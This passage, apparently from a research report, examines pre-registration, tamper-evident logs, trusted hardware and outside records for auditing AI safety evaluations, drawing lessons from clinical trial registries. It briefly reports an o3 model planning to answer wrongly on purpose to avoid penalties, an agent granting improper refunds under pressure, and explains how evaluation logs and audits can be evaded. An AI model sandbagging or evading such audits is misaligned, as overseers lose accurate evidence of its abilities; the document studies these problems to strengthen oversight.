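As a remedy, Thomas and colleagues propose registering an analysis before the model it will run on is released. The researcher settles the method on current models, registers it with a list of eligible model families, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The team tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated (assumed to be none), and the second was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories (about half the time). Across 20 models and 11 ways of prompting, they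 looked for setups that gave a false result on one model and checked whether the next model repeated it. The false result disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also registered the experiment itself in March 2026, before the confirmatory model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven setups that had given a false result on the previous model, six did not give one on Grok 4.20.

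The diary figure of 72.7% may reflect luck more than manipulation. A setup counted as giving a false result if its model chose the second day for at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach that mark about 31% of the time, so we would expect about 69% of false results to disappear on the next model even if the prompts had no effect. This makes the figure weaker evidence that manipulative prompts fail to transfer, but it doesn't weaken the case for the remedy, since lucky results are also worth removing.

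That study used models as measuring instruments, as a safety evaluation uses a judge model. A developer could therefore register that it will use the first suitable judge model another company releases after a set date. The developer couldn't tune the instructions to a judge that didn't exist yet. Some leniency would remain, because more than a quarter of the false results in the study carried over to the next model. The developer might also have to delay its report until a suitable judge was released.

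The same idea can apply to the model under test if the developer registers before training begins. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a registration for statistical prediction in two parts, the first completed before training, because fixing the type of model that early would be too restrictive. An AI developer could likewise timestamp the test, judge and threshold before training, then add the model's fingerprint once it has chosen the version to release. It would still control the training and could test every checkpoint, so early registration works best with test items the developer hasn't seen. If an outsider held those items and ran them once on the fingerprinted model, the developer could still practise on similar prompts, but it couldn't improve its chances much without making the model safer on that kind of prompt.

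### Registries, proposed and in use

*Evaluation Cards* includes registration in a broader list of reporting commitments. The list draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and covers five stages, from design to publication. Before a test begins, evaluators should document the protocol, the scoring method, any held-out items, the pilot runs and the risk that the model has already seen the questions. During the test, they should log the runs and any fixes.

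The online platform built on this list covers less. It mainly displays what evaluators have already published, and leaves commitments made before a run, pilot runs and mid-run fixes to separate registries. It has a field for a link to the registration, but that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database. A few of the benchmarks may have been registered anyway, because the platform collects most of its information automatically and could have missed some links.

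Researchers can already register AI evaluations on general-purpose sites, as Gringras did with OSF and Thomas and colleagues did with AsPredicted. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Carro and colleagues recommend sending plans for sensitive tests to a secure third party or a review board, but they do not say who would run a permanent registry.

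PRML has a public registry specifically for AI evaluations and connects to several testing tools, including the institute's own. In August 2026, Manifund described adoption of this kind of software as close to zero. One assurance firm told the project that its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing begins. That may well be enough for the firm's clients, but if the plan isn't public, outsiders have to take the firm's word for the timing. A timestamped hash would let the firm prove the timing later to anyone it showed the plan to.

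A broader proposal, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, would link a registry to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the result. Its author ended up doubting that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Writing up failed experiments takes time, companies would keep some work private, and the registry would need support from many researchers. Dangerous research is a particular problem, because registering an experiment and then publishing nothing may reveal that it worked.

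These objections are weaker for a company's release tests. The company already has to write up its results for the system card, and a registry could be useful with only one participant, since its main purpose would be to hold that company to its plan. The company could still reveal something by staying silent, though a confidential report to a government body could reduce that risk. Speed is probably a bigger obstacle. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their full procedure doesn't suit tests with very short deadlines or routine tests with settled methods, and many release tests fit both descriptions. For those, a company could register one standing plan for all its models and add only a new fingerprint before each release.

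## What clinical trial registries caught and missed

Medicine has far more experience with registration than AI does. The US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require registration before publishing a trial. Drug companies were already sending their trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because they needed its approval to sell a drug. Researchers have since compared these records with journal articles to see what companies and universities left out.

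### The drug regulator's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, looked up 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's reviews and searched for the matching journal articles. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application. The trial's plan names the primary outcome (the main measure of success) and the method of analysis. The company later submits its raw data, which FDA statisticians analyze themselves. Because the companies supplied the data, the FDA's files were less independent than a bookmaker's page. But a company that kept a failed trial out of the journals couldn't remove it from those files.

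| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same verdict) | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

"Questionable" trials included those that missed their primary outcome but did well on several others. In the published papers, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51% of the trials it reviewed to be positive. Positive trials were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgement. For the British betting affiliates, the equivalent ratio between publicised wins and losses was about ten.

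The 11 papers that presented a disappointing trial as positive usually did so by highlighting a different result. Nine omitted the result for the primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence. Overall, the drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and by 0.31 in the FDA's data, so doctors who relied on the journals would have overestimated the benefit.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the files that colleagues happened to have obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA had approved the oldest of the drugs, Prozac, in 1987, so some of this evidence had been in the agency's files for about twenty years.

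A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the other 15 appeared with the correct verdict, up from about one in ten for the older drugs. Published results overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones, and by about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

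The remaining problems involved just two of the four drugs. The maker of one, vilazodone, ran seven trials, of which two succeeded and five failed. Journals published both successes and none of the failures, so their readers would have seen only the successes.

The follow-up's list gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 reached a journal in some form, but six of the eight without a number did not. Registration may have made those 22 harder to hide. But the journals' rule could also have produced this pattern, because a company had less reason to register a trial it didn't plan to publish.

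Both studies measured how well the drugs worked, not how safe they were. In separate work, Turner had found that reports of serious side effects in the older trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information.

### When the published outcome is not the registered one

A registry also lets readers check whether a published trial reports the outcome its researchers originally chose. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, checked 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from the journals with the highest impact factors. They found no registration for 89 of the trials, although the journals' registration rule was by then three years old. Only 147 had a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended. Even this standard is lenient, because researchers may see some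 results before a trial ends.

Of those 147 trials, 46 showed a discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. The effect of the change was clear in 23 cases, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result. So a reader could confirm for only 101 of the 323 trials, or 31%, that the researchers had chosen the published outcome before the trial ended.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials that broke the reporting guidelines, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

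The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters the researchers sent them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. Readers could do so, but the comparison took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals also said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, which is unconvincing because their papers included many unplanned ones. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

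Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* also made some fairer objections. They argued that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one, and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues themselves found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol. However, the guidelines allow researchers to change an outcome as long as they disclose the change in the paper. The 58 faulty reports also didn't necessarily have misleading conclusions, because an undeclared extra secondary outcome is much less serious than a missing primary one. Thirteen of the 67 trials had a primary outcome missing.

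The results in a journal article can differ from those posted in a registry for the same trial. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one difference in 74% of the large late-stage trials they checked.

### Success rates before and after registration

If researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes, registration should have reduced the share of trials reporting a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

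None of the earlier trials was in the registry before publication, and all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to pick their main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in nearly half of these trials, close to the 57% of the earlier period.

Kaplan and Irvin state that their design can't show that registration caused the drop. Eighteen of the 25 later trials started between 1991 and 1999, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their researchers registered them before publication but after the work had begun, so for most of the sample the registry can't prove that the primary outcome was fixed in advance. Ordinary heart care also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the NHLBI became more involved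 in running the trials it paid for.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* similarly compares trials of neurological and psychiatric drugs before and after a 2007 US law that made registration and public results compulsory for many trials. Among trials without a positive result, 10 of 29 went unpublished before the law and none of six afterwards. The second group is small, and the study included only "pivotal" trials, the main ones supporting an approval. Turner and colleagues point out in their follow-up that trials often get this label after they succeed. The study could therefore miss the failures that a company is most likely to withhold, another case of survivorship bias.

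### Late and missing results

The 2007 law gives sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, one year to post their results after collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The US government didn't settle exactly which trials this covered until a decade later, and the first results under the clarified rules were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523.

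The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign of enforcement. By the time of Turner and colleagues' follow-up, the uncollected fines had passed $5 billion. The FDA does send warnings. According to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, the most recent went to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026. But the agency still doesn't publish compliance figures, so a University of Oxford group tracks them in the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*

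The newest European figures are hard to reconcile. A law in force since 2022 also gives sponsors a year to publish results. In May 2026, Bruckner reported in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that of the first 234 trials due, 116 had results on time, 20 had them late, and 98 (42%) had no substantive results. Six months later, Bruckner reported in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that, by the agency's own count, fewer than 10% of due trials lacked results.

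Some of the improvement may be real, because health groups complained to the agency in June and it has since added email reminders. But regulators don't appear to check the contents of documents that sponsors upload, and earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data. A nearly empty document could therefore count as a result in the agency's figures but not in the May study. The agency also has information about deadline extensions that outsiders lack.

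Sponsors can also avoid a deadline by never declaring the trial finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers deliberately left completed trials marked as "ongoing". A registry for AI evaluations would need a fixed end date for each entry to prevent this.

These counts don't show that sponsors withheld results because the results were bad. Neglect probably explains many of the missing results, since organisations without a drug to sell did worse than companies. In DeVito and colleagues' study, the US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) gives a reporting rate within three years of 21% for public-sector trials in France and 69% for private ones. Outsiders could still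 see from the registry that these trials existed and that results were due. They had no such record for the Chinese AI models without safety results.

### Three conditions for a registry to work

Experience with clinical trial registries suggests that a registry exposes missing results only if trials must be registered to count, someone compares the registry with the published results, and discrepancies have consequences.

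Researchers are more likely to register trials when they must do so to get something they want. In 2005, as the journals' rule took effect, the rate of registration on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73% in five months. But some researchers don't follow even a widely known rule. HealthExec, a health news site, reports on a study that started from 113 trial protocols approved in 2007 and found that researchers had registered only 61% within a month of starting.

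Comparing registrations with reported results requires people with time and access. Bruckner reports that, until recently, at least one national regulator in Europe couldn't identify which of its trials had overdue results. Academics did the best-known audits on their own initiative, and Goldacre and colleagues ran theirs for six weeks.

Consequences are the weakest part of the registry system, but they seem to matter. The FDA sometimes asks a company for further studies when it approves a drug. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, a 2026 RAPS news report, describes research that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. A company has more to lose by ignoring a request attached to its product's approval than by missing a deadline that nobody enforces. These are different kinds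 of trial, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

Some of the problems medical registries had should be easier to solve in AI evaluation. COMPare's researchers spent hours matching outcomes described in different words, but a program could compare a registered threshold or number of runs with a log in seconds. AI also has relatively few leading developers, and they run many tests. This may help because DeVito and colleagues found that the most experienced trial sponsors had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time compared with the least experienced. Developers also publish their own system cards, so they can't blame a journal editor for a missing result.

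Registration deadlines would have to be much tighter for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. US rules let a sponsor register a trial up to 21 days after enrolling the first patient, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The delay does little harm when a trial takes months, but an evaluation run can be over in an afternoon. A year's wait for the results would also be too long, because the company might have replaced the model by then.

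The bigger difference is that an AI evaluation is much easier to repeat than a drug trial. A useless drug will show a statistically significant benefit by luck in about one trial in 40. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, so a company would need some 17,600 patients, on average, to get one lucky success. A developer in the earlier example had an even chance of getting the score it wanted from ten runs of 200 prompts, or 2,000 answers. Medical registries mainly have to reveal withheld trials and switched outcomes, while a registry for AI would also have to deal with developers that run a test many times before registering it.

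Requiring registration of every run would probably fail, since developers run tests constantly during training. Medicine doesn't require every study to be registered either. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the 500,000 studies in the registry, including phase 1 drug trials (the first small tests in people), fall outside the 2007 law. Customers or regulators could instead accept only registered runs as evidence for a safety claim and treat the rest as exploratory.

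That rule would still leave unregistered runs hidden. Even before medicine had public registries, ethics committees had lists of planned trials, whether or not anyone registered or published them, because researchers normally need a committee's approval to give patients an experimental drug. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) used the files of two Danish committees to compare approved protocols with published papers. AI has no equivalent list, because a developer needs nobody's permission to run a safety test on its own model. An auditor could use a registry to find registered runs that the developer failed to report, but not runs that the developer never registered.

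## Logs that cannot be altered unnoticed, and runs that were never logged

An auditor looking for unregistered runs would probably start with the developer's own run log. The log helps only if each entry is detailed enough for an outsider to work out how the run produced its score, and if the auditor knows that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. Both problems have good technical solutions, but a developer can still leave a run out of the log.

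### What each entry should contain

A log entry should cover everything from the task to the judge's decision, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. It should include the full text that the model received, which can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold adds tools and instructions, and the model's provider may add a system prompt.

The log should also include failed attempts that the software retried, the material given to the judge, and why the run stopped, such as a time limit or a cost cap. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes also logging human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, and the reasons for them. A developer that discarded a run because of a faulty judge would then have to record who made that decision and why.

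These details matter most in tests of dangerous ability, where a low score is the welcome result. Missing software can hide an ability, as can a refusal. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the research group Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. In another case, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included a plan to answer science questions wrongly on purpose to avoid being penalised for performing too well. The score alone would not distinguish between these causes of failure.

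Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline to show how much a score reported alone can leave out. In this test, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent can look up and change bookings, but it must follow the airline's policy. The researchers scored 13 models by how often they succeeded five times out of five on the same task, and the average was 20.8%.

When the researchers read the logs, they found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a bug that marked correct actions as wrong. Without the flawed tasks, the average rose to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the flawed half. The corrected average may be slightly too high, since the automated search for flaws covered only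 failed runs and would have missed errors that let an agent pass.

The logs also revealed a safety problem that the overall scores did not show. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

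Two auditors can still read the same log differently, though having the full log at least lets them see what they disagree about. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the transcripts to two AI judges, the judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks as flawed, compared with 25 in the researchers' own manual check. An earlier manual check by a team at Amazon had flagged 24, and the two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks.

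### A hash chain with three entries

The codes that let a developer commit to a secret plan can also protect a log. In a hash chain, a program calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

code 1 = hash(entry 1)

code 2 = hash(entry 2 + code 1)

code 3 = hash(entry 3 + code 2)

Suppose a developer runs the 200-prompt test three times and gets 16, 21 and 9 harmful answers. Later it changes the 21 to 11. The codes in this table are invented and only four characters long for simplicity.

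| Entry | Harmful answers as logged | Stored code | Code recalculated after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 of 200 | 5d1c | 5d1c |
| 2 | 21 of 200 | a07e | 38f2 |
| 3 | 9 of 200 | c94b | 6be0 |

The recalculated code for entry 2 doesn't match the stored one. The developer could replace the stored code, but then entry 3 would fail the check because its code depends on code 2. In a longer log, every later entry would fail too. Deleting entry 2 would make the same entries fail.

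This check misses two kinds of tampering. If the developer deletes the last entry, the first two still form a valid chain. The developer can also change entry 2 and recalculate every code from there on, which produces a consistent chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a hash-chained log that adds about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, a developer could rewrite a log of 100,000 entries in about five seconds.

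### Why an outsider has to hold a checkpoint

Neither trick works if someone the developer doesn't control already has a copy of the latest code, called a checkpoint. If a regulator received the code c94b on 1 March, the developer can't later produce a different set of three entries whose final code is c94b. This one short code protects every entry logged before it without revealing what the entries contain.

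Checking a single entry against a hash chain means recalculating every code after it, so large logs often use a Merkle tree instead. The program hashes each entry, then combines the codes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one code, the root, is left. With four runs, the calculation is:

A = hash(code 1 + code 2)

B = hash(code 3 + code 4)

root = hash(A + B)

Here each numbered code is the hash of its own entry. To prove that run 3 is in the log, the developer discloses entry 3, code 4 and A. An outsider can calculate code 3, then B, then the root, and compare the root with the checkpoint. The other three entries stay private. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a design for logging AI agents on personal computers, reports that the proof needs only 14 codes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of last month's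 log, unchanged, with new entries added at the end.

Merkle proofs also make it easy to disclose selectively. A developer could prove that three runs with good results are in the log without mentioning the other seven, so an auditor should ask for the total number of entries as well as the root.

Like a hash chain, a Merkle tree needs an outside checkpoint. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree, and recommends comparing roots with outside parties. A developer testing a model on its own machines has that control.

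Putting checkpoints on a public blockchain cost Bindschaedler and colleagues only $2.30 for 100,000 entries, with one checkpoint per hundred. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral outsider. Otherwise, a timestamping service or a public log may be simpler and cheaper, and a developer and a regulator could easily agree on one of these in advance. They also have to agree on which log counts, or the developer could keep two, file checkpoints for both and show only the better one.

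Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and split history in simulated agent activity, with no false alarms. But they state that completeness is not a goal. Their recorder protects the events that reach it, and some events may never reach it.

A developer that files a checkpoint on the first of each month can run a test on the 10th, dislike the score and delete the entry unnoticed on the 11th. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window. Logging the start of each run and filing a checkpoint before any results come in would be better still. A run abandoned after a bad score would then remain in the log as a start with no finish, and the developer could hide a run only by never logging it.

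### What trusted hardware can attest

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. If a run produced 21 harmful answers and the developer logged 9, the chain will preserve the 9. A trusted execution environment can prevent this kind of lie. It is a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't inspect or interfere with, if the chip works as its manufacturer intended.

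The chip uses remote attestation to prove what software it is running, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains. When the sealed area starts up, the chip calculates a hash of the software inside. An outside verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together with a secret key. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hash matches the approved software, and that the random number is the one it sent. This last check prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

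*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer loads the encrypted model into the sealed area, and an auditor loads the encrypted test code and prompts. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and prompts to the result. The statement goes into a public log. Neither side has to show the other its secrets. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes attestations that also cover the system prompt, so a developer couldn't add a protective one unnoticed.

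The design also lets the hardware confirm, when a customer sends a prompt, that the model answering has the same hash as the one that was tested. If Meta's 2025 leaderboard entry had come with such an attestation, anyone could have seen that it was not the Maverick model that people could download.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's secure environment and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), about 48 times the $0.12 price on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but this matches its price for ordinary processors without the secure environment. Even at the higher price, 200 answers of 500 tokens each would cost under $6 with a model of this size. The team expected secure GPUs to reduce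 the overhead to perhaps five times.

Model size was a more serious obstacle, since the largest models need many GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the main limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that encrypt the links between Nvidia's GPUs and provide attestation for the whole arrangement.

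Attestation shows that a specific model was given a specific test and got a specific result. Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips before. Bicakci adds that attestation doesn't certify good judgement, so an unusually lenient judge's results would get a valid signature too.

The signature also doesn't show how many other times the developer ran the test. An outside auditor who supplies the encrypted prompts for every run can count the runs. But a developer that owns the test can run it fifty times on ordinary machines, then once on the secure machine.

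### The unlogged eleventh run

Suppose a developer's log holds ten runs of the 200-prompt test. The hash chain passes verification, a regulator has the checkpoint, every run has a hardware attestation, and the published report contains all ten scores. The developer states, "We reported every run of this test."

At least two histories fit this evidence. The developer may have run the test only ten times, in which case the statement is true. Or it may have run the test an eleventh time, got 24 harmful answers, and neither logged nor reported the run, in which case the statement is false.

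Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this observation in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They discuss agents that act for a company, for example by sending emails, and claims that every action of some kind followed a stated policy. A claim about test runs has the same form if each run counts as an action and the policy is that its score must appear in the report.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. An auditing rule is "sound" if it never declares a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted. The argument then has three steps:

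1. The auditor sees only the records. If two histories leave identical records, the auditor's rule must give the same verdict on both.
2. Suppose the claim is true in one of those histories and false in the other. "Supported" would be wrong about one of them, and "contradicted" would be wrong about the other. A sound rule can only answer "undecidable".
3. Take any history in which the claim is true, and add one unreported run that the developer doesn't log. If no independent record changes, the auditor sees exactly what they saw before, but the claim is now false. By step 2, the verdict must be "undecidable".

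So a sound auditor can never declare the claim supported if an extra run could always have happened without changing any independent record. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't change this, because they are calculated from the log's entries, and an unlogged run has no entry.

The proof is simple and depends on the condition in step 3. If every run had to pass through a meter that the developer didn't control, the eleventh run would leave a trace and the proof would no longer apply. The standard is also strict, because a sound rule may never be wrong. Financial auditors work from samples and accept some risk of error, an approach that Zhao and colleagues leave aside. An auditor might reasonably think an eleventh run unlikely, but that would be a judgement about the developer's honesty rather than a finding from the log.

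The assumption that developers never invent entries is generous, because a developer could pad its log with good runs that never took place. Hardware attestation is most useful here, since the hardware can't produce a signature for a run that didn't happen. Financial auditors distinguish occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) from completeness (whether all events were recorded), and attestation is good evidence only of occurrence.

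### Three possible verdicts

Zhao and colleagues require a claim to state, before anyone checks it, the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We reported every run of this test" is too vague. A better version would be "Every run of version 3 of this test that our staff or contractors started between 1 March and 31 May, on any variant of the model and including runs that crashed, appears in the appendix with its score." The developer would also have to name the records that an auditor could compare with the appendix.

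| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log has eleven runs and the report has ten | Contradicted | The developer's own log shows the missing run |
| The log and the report agree, and nobody else recorded the runs | Undecidable | An unlogged run would have left the same evidence |
| An outside record shows activity that isn't in the log, but not what it was | Undecidable | It might have been a run of this test or something else |
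| The log and the report agree with an outside record that no run can bypass | Supported | An unreported run would have appeared in the outside record |

The third row matches a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues. An agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't blame the agent until another record shows who sent it.

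An auditor can refute the claim with a single authenticated exception, even if half of the other records have disappeared. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any missing run, wherever it took place.

A log without an outside record is still useful, because it can expose selective reporting when the testing software records every run but the people writing the system card choose which results to include. In a large company, the people who run the tests are probably not the ones who write the system card. If the software logs every run automatically, anyone who wants to hide a run has to bypass the logging before the test begins, when nobody knows whether the score will be worth hiding.

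### Twenty-eight falsified logs

The framework that runs an AI agent usually also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen widely used agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that the framework could only add to, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable.

To find out what a hash chain would catch, the researchers modified one scaffold, the coding assistant aider, to falsify its log. They ran it 28 times on small programming tasks. In 14 runs, it left the model's first reply out of the log. In the other 14, it added a paragraph, falsely attributed to the model, saying that all the tests had been rerun and had passed. Aider's log had its own hash chain, which still verified on all 28 runs.

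That result was predictable, because the chain covers whatever aider writes, and aider's entries were false from the start. Comparing them with a second log was more informative. The agents ran inside a sandbox, a closed test environment that kept its own record of everything that passed between aider and the model. The researchers compared the two logs in both directions and found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs.

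They call this their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before starting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, then altered copies of 66 of the logs. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. An earlier test had found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions they had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. They reduced that number to one only after reading some of the logs and adding more exceptions.

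Careful reading was a poor substitute for the second log. Twenty volunteers, voting in threes, flagged 37% of the altered logs as altered, but also 10% of the genuine ones. The AI model that was best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the genuine ones.

The comparison also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. When a model sends several commands in one reply, the popular scaffold SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single command, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This and similar rejections left 37 of 412 commands out of the logs in the GPT-5.5 runs, affecting 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs. A developer using such a scaffold for a safety test could publish all of the scaffold's logs in good faith and still omit some of what the model tried to do.

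These experiments concern messages missing from the logs of known runs. Dai and colleagues did not test whether a second log would reveal that an entire run was missing. It would do so only if the run took place inside the sandbox, and a developer with something to hide could run the test elsewhere.

The method also assumes that the sandbox operator is honest. As a check on the operator, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the operator's. When a developer tests its own model in-house, it is both the sandbox operator and the model provider, so both records would come from the company under audit.

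## Finding missing runs and abandoned model variants

An auditor looking for a run that a developer left out of its log needs a record from someone who was bound to notice the run. Stake.com was in that position with the tipsters because it knows about every bet placed on its site. A developer needs much less outside help to test its own model, but several other parties or systems may record some of the activity.

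### Who could play the bookmaker's part

| Record keeper | What it records | Who controls it | Runs that escape it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host of a private test set | Each submitted model and its score | The host | Runs on a copy or imitation of the test |
| Outside evaluator's server | Each prompt, answer and score | The evaluator | Runs on a copy or imitation of the test |
| Gateway that serves the model | Time, account, model name and length of each call | The developer or a cloud company | Runs on model files loaded directly |
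| Cluster's job scheduler | Start, end, status and chips used for each job | Whoever runs the cluster, often the developer | Tests inside another job, or on other machines |
| Cloud provider's bills | Chip-hours or usage per customer and period | The provider | Runs on the developer's own machines or with another provider |

The host of a private test set and an outside evaluator both know which test they are scoring, so they can count official attempts as reliably as a bookmaker counts bets. But the host scores whatever model the developer submits, and the evaluator's server sends prompts to a model that may still be on the developer's machines. A developer that has saved the prompts, or written 200 similar ones, can test fifty other checkpoints in private, and the outside record will still show one attempt.

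A gateway is a service that passes requests on to a model. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) proposes using one to track what companies spend on AI. The gateway would log the time, model, account and length of every call, but never the prompt or the answer. An auditor could therefore see 200 calls to a checkpoint but not whether they were a safety test. The gateway could also store a hash of each prompt, which the auditor could compare with hashes of the test's prompts without reading anyone's messages. However, changing one character of a prompt would prevent a match, and staff who have the model's files can avoid the gateway by loading them on a spare machine.

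Zhao and colleagues count the gateway's record as independent if another team runs the gateway. But when the whole company makes the claim, both teams belong to the audited party.

A job scheduler assigns work to the chips in a cluster. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) uses six months of scheduler records from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. For each job, the records include the submission, start and end times, the chips requested, the working directory, and whether the job finished, failed or was cancelled. Such records would include crashed and abandoned runs that staff might leave out of a manual log.

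An auditor couldn't treat every cancelled job as suspicious. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese medical AI project that had an 800-GPU cluster to itself. Cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the GPU time. The researchers usually set a generous limit on training and cancelled the job once the model stopped improving, so cancelling was a normal way to finish.

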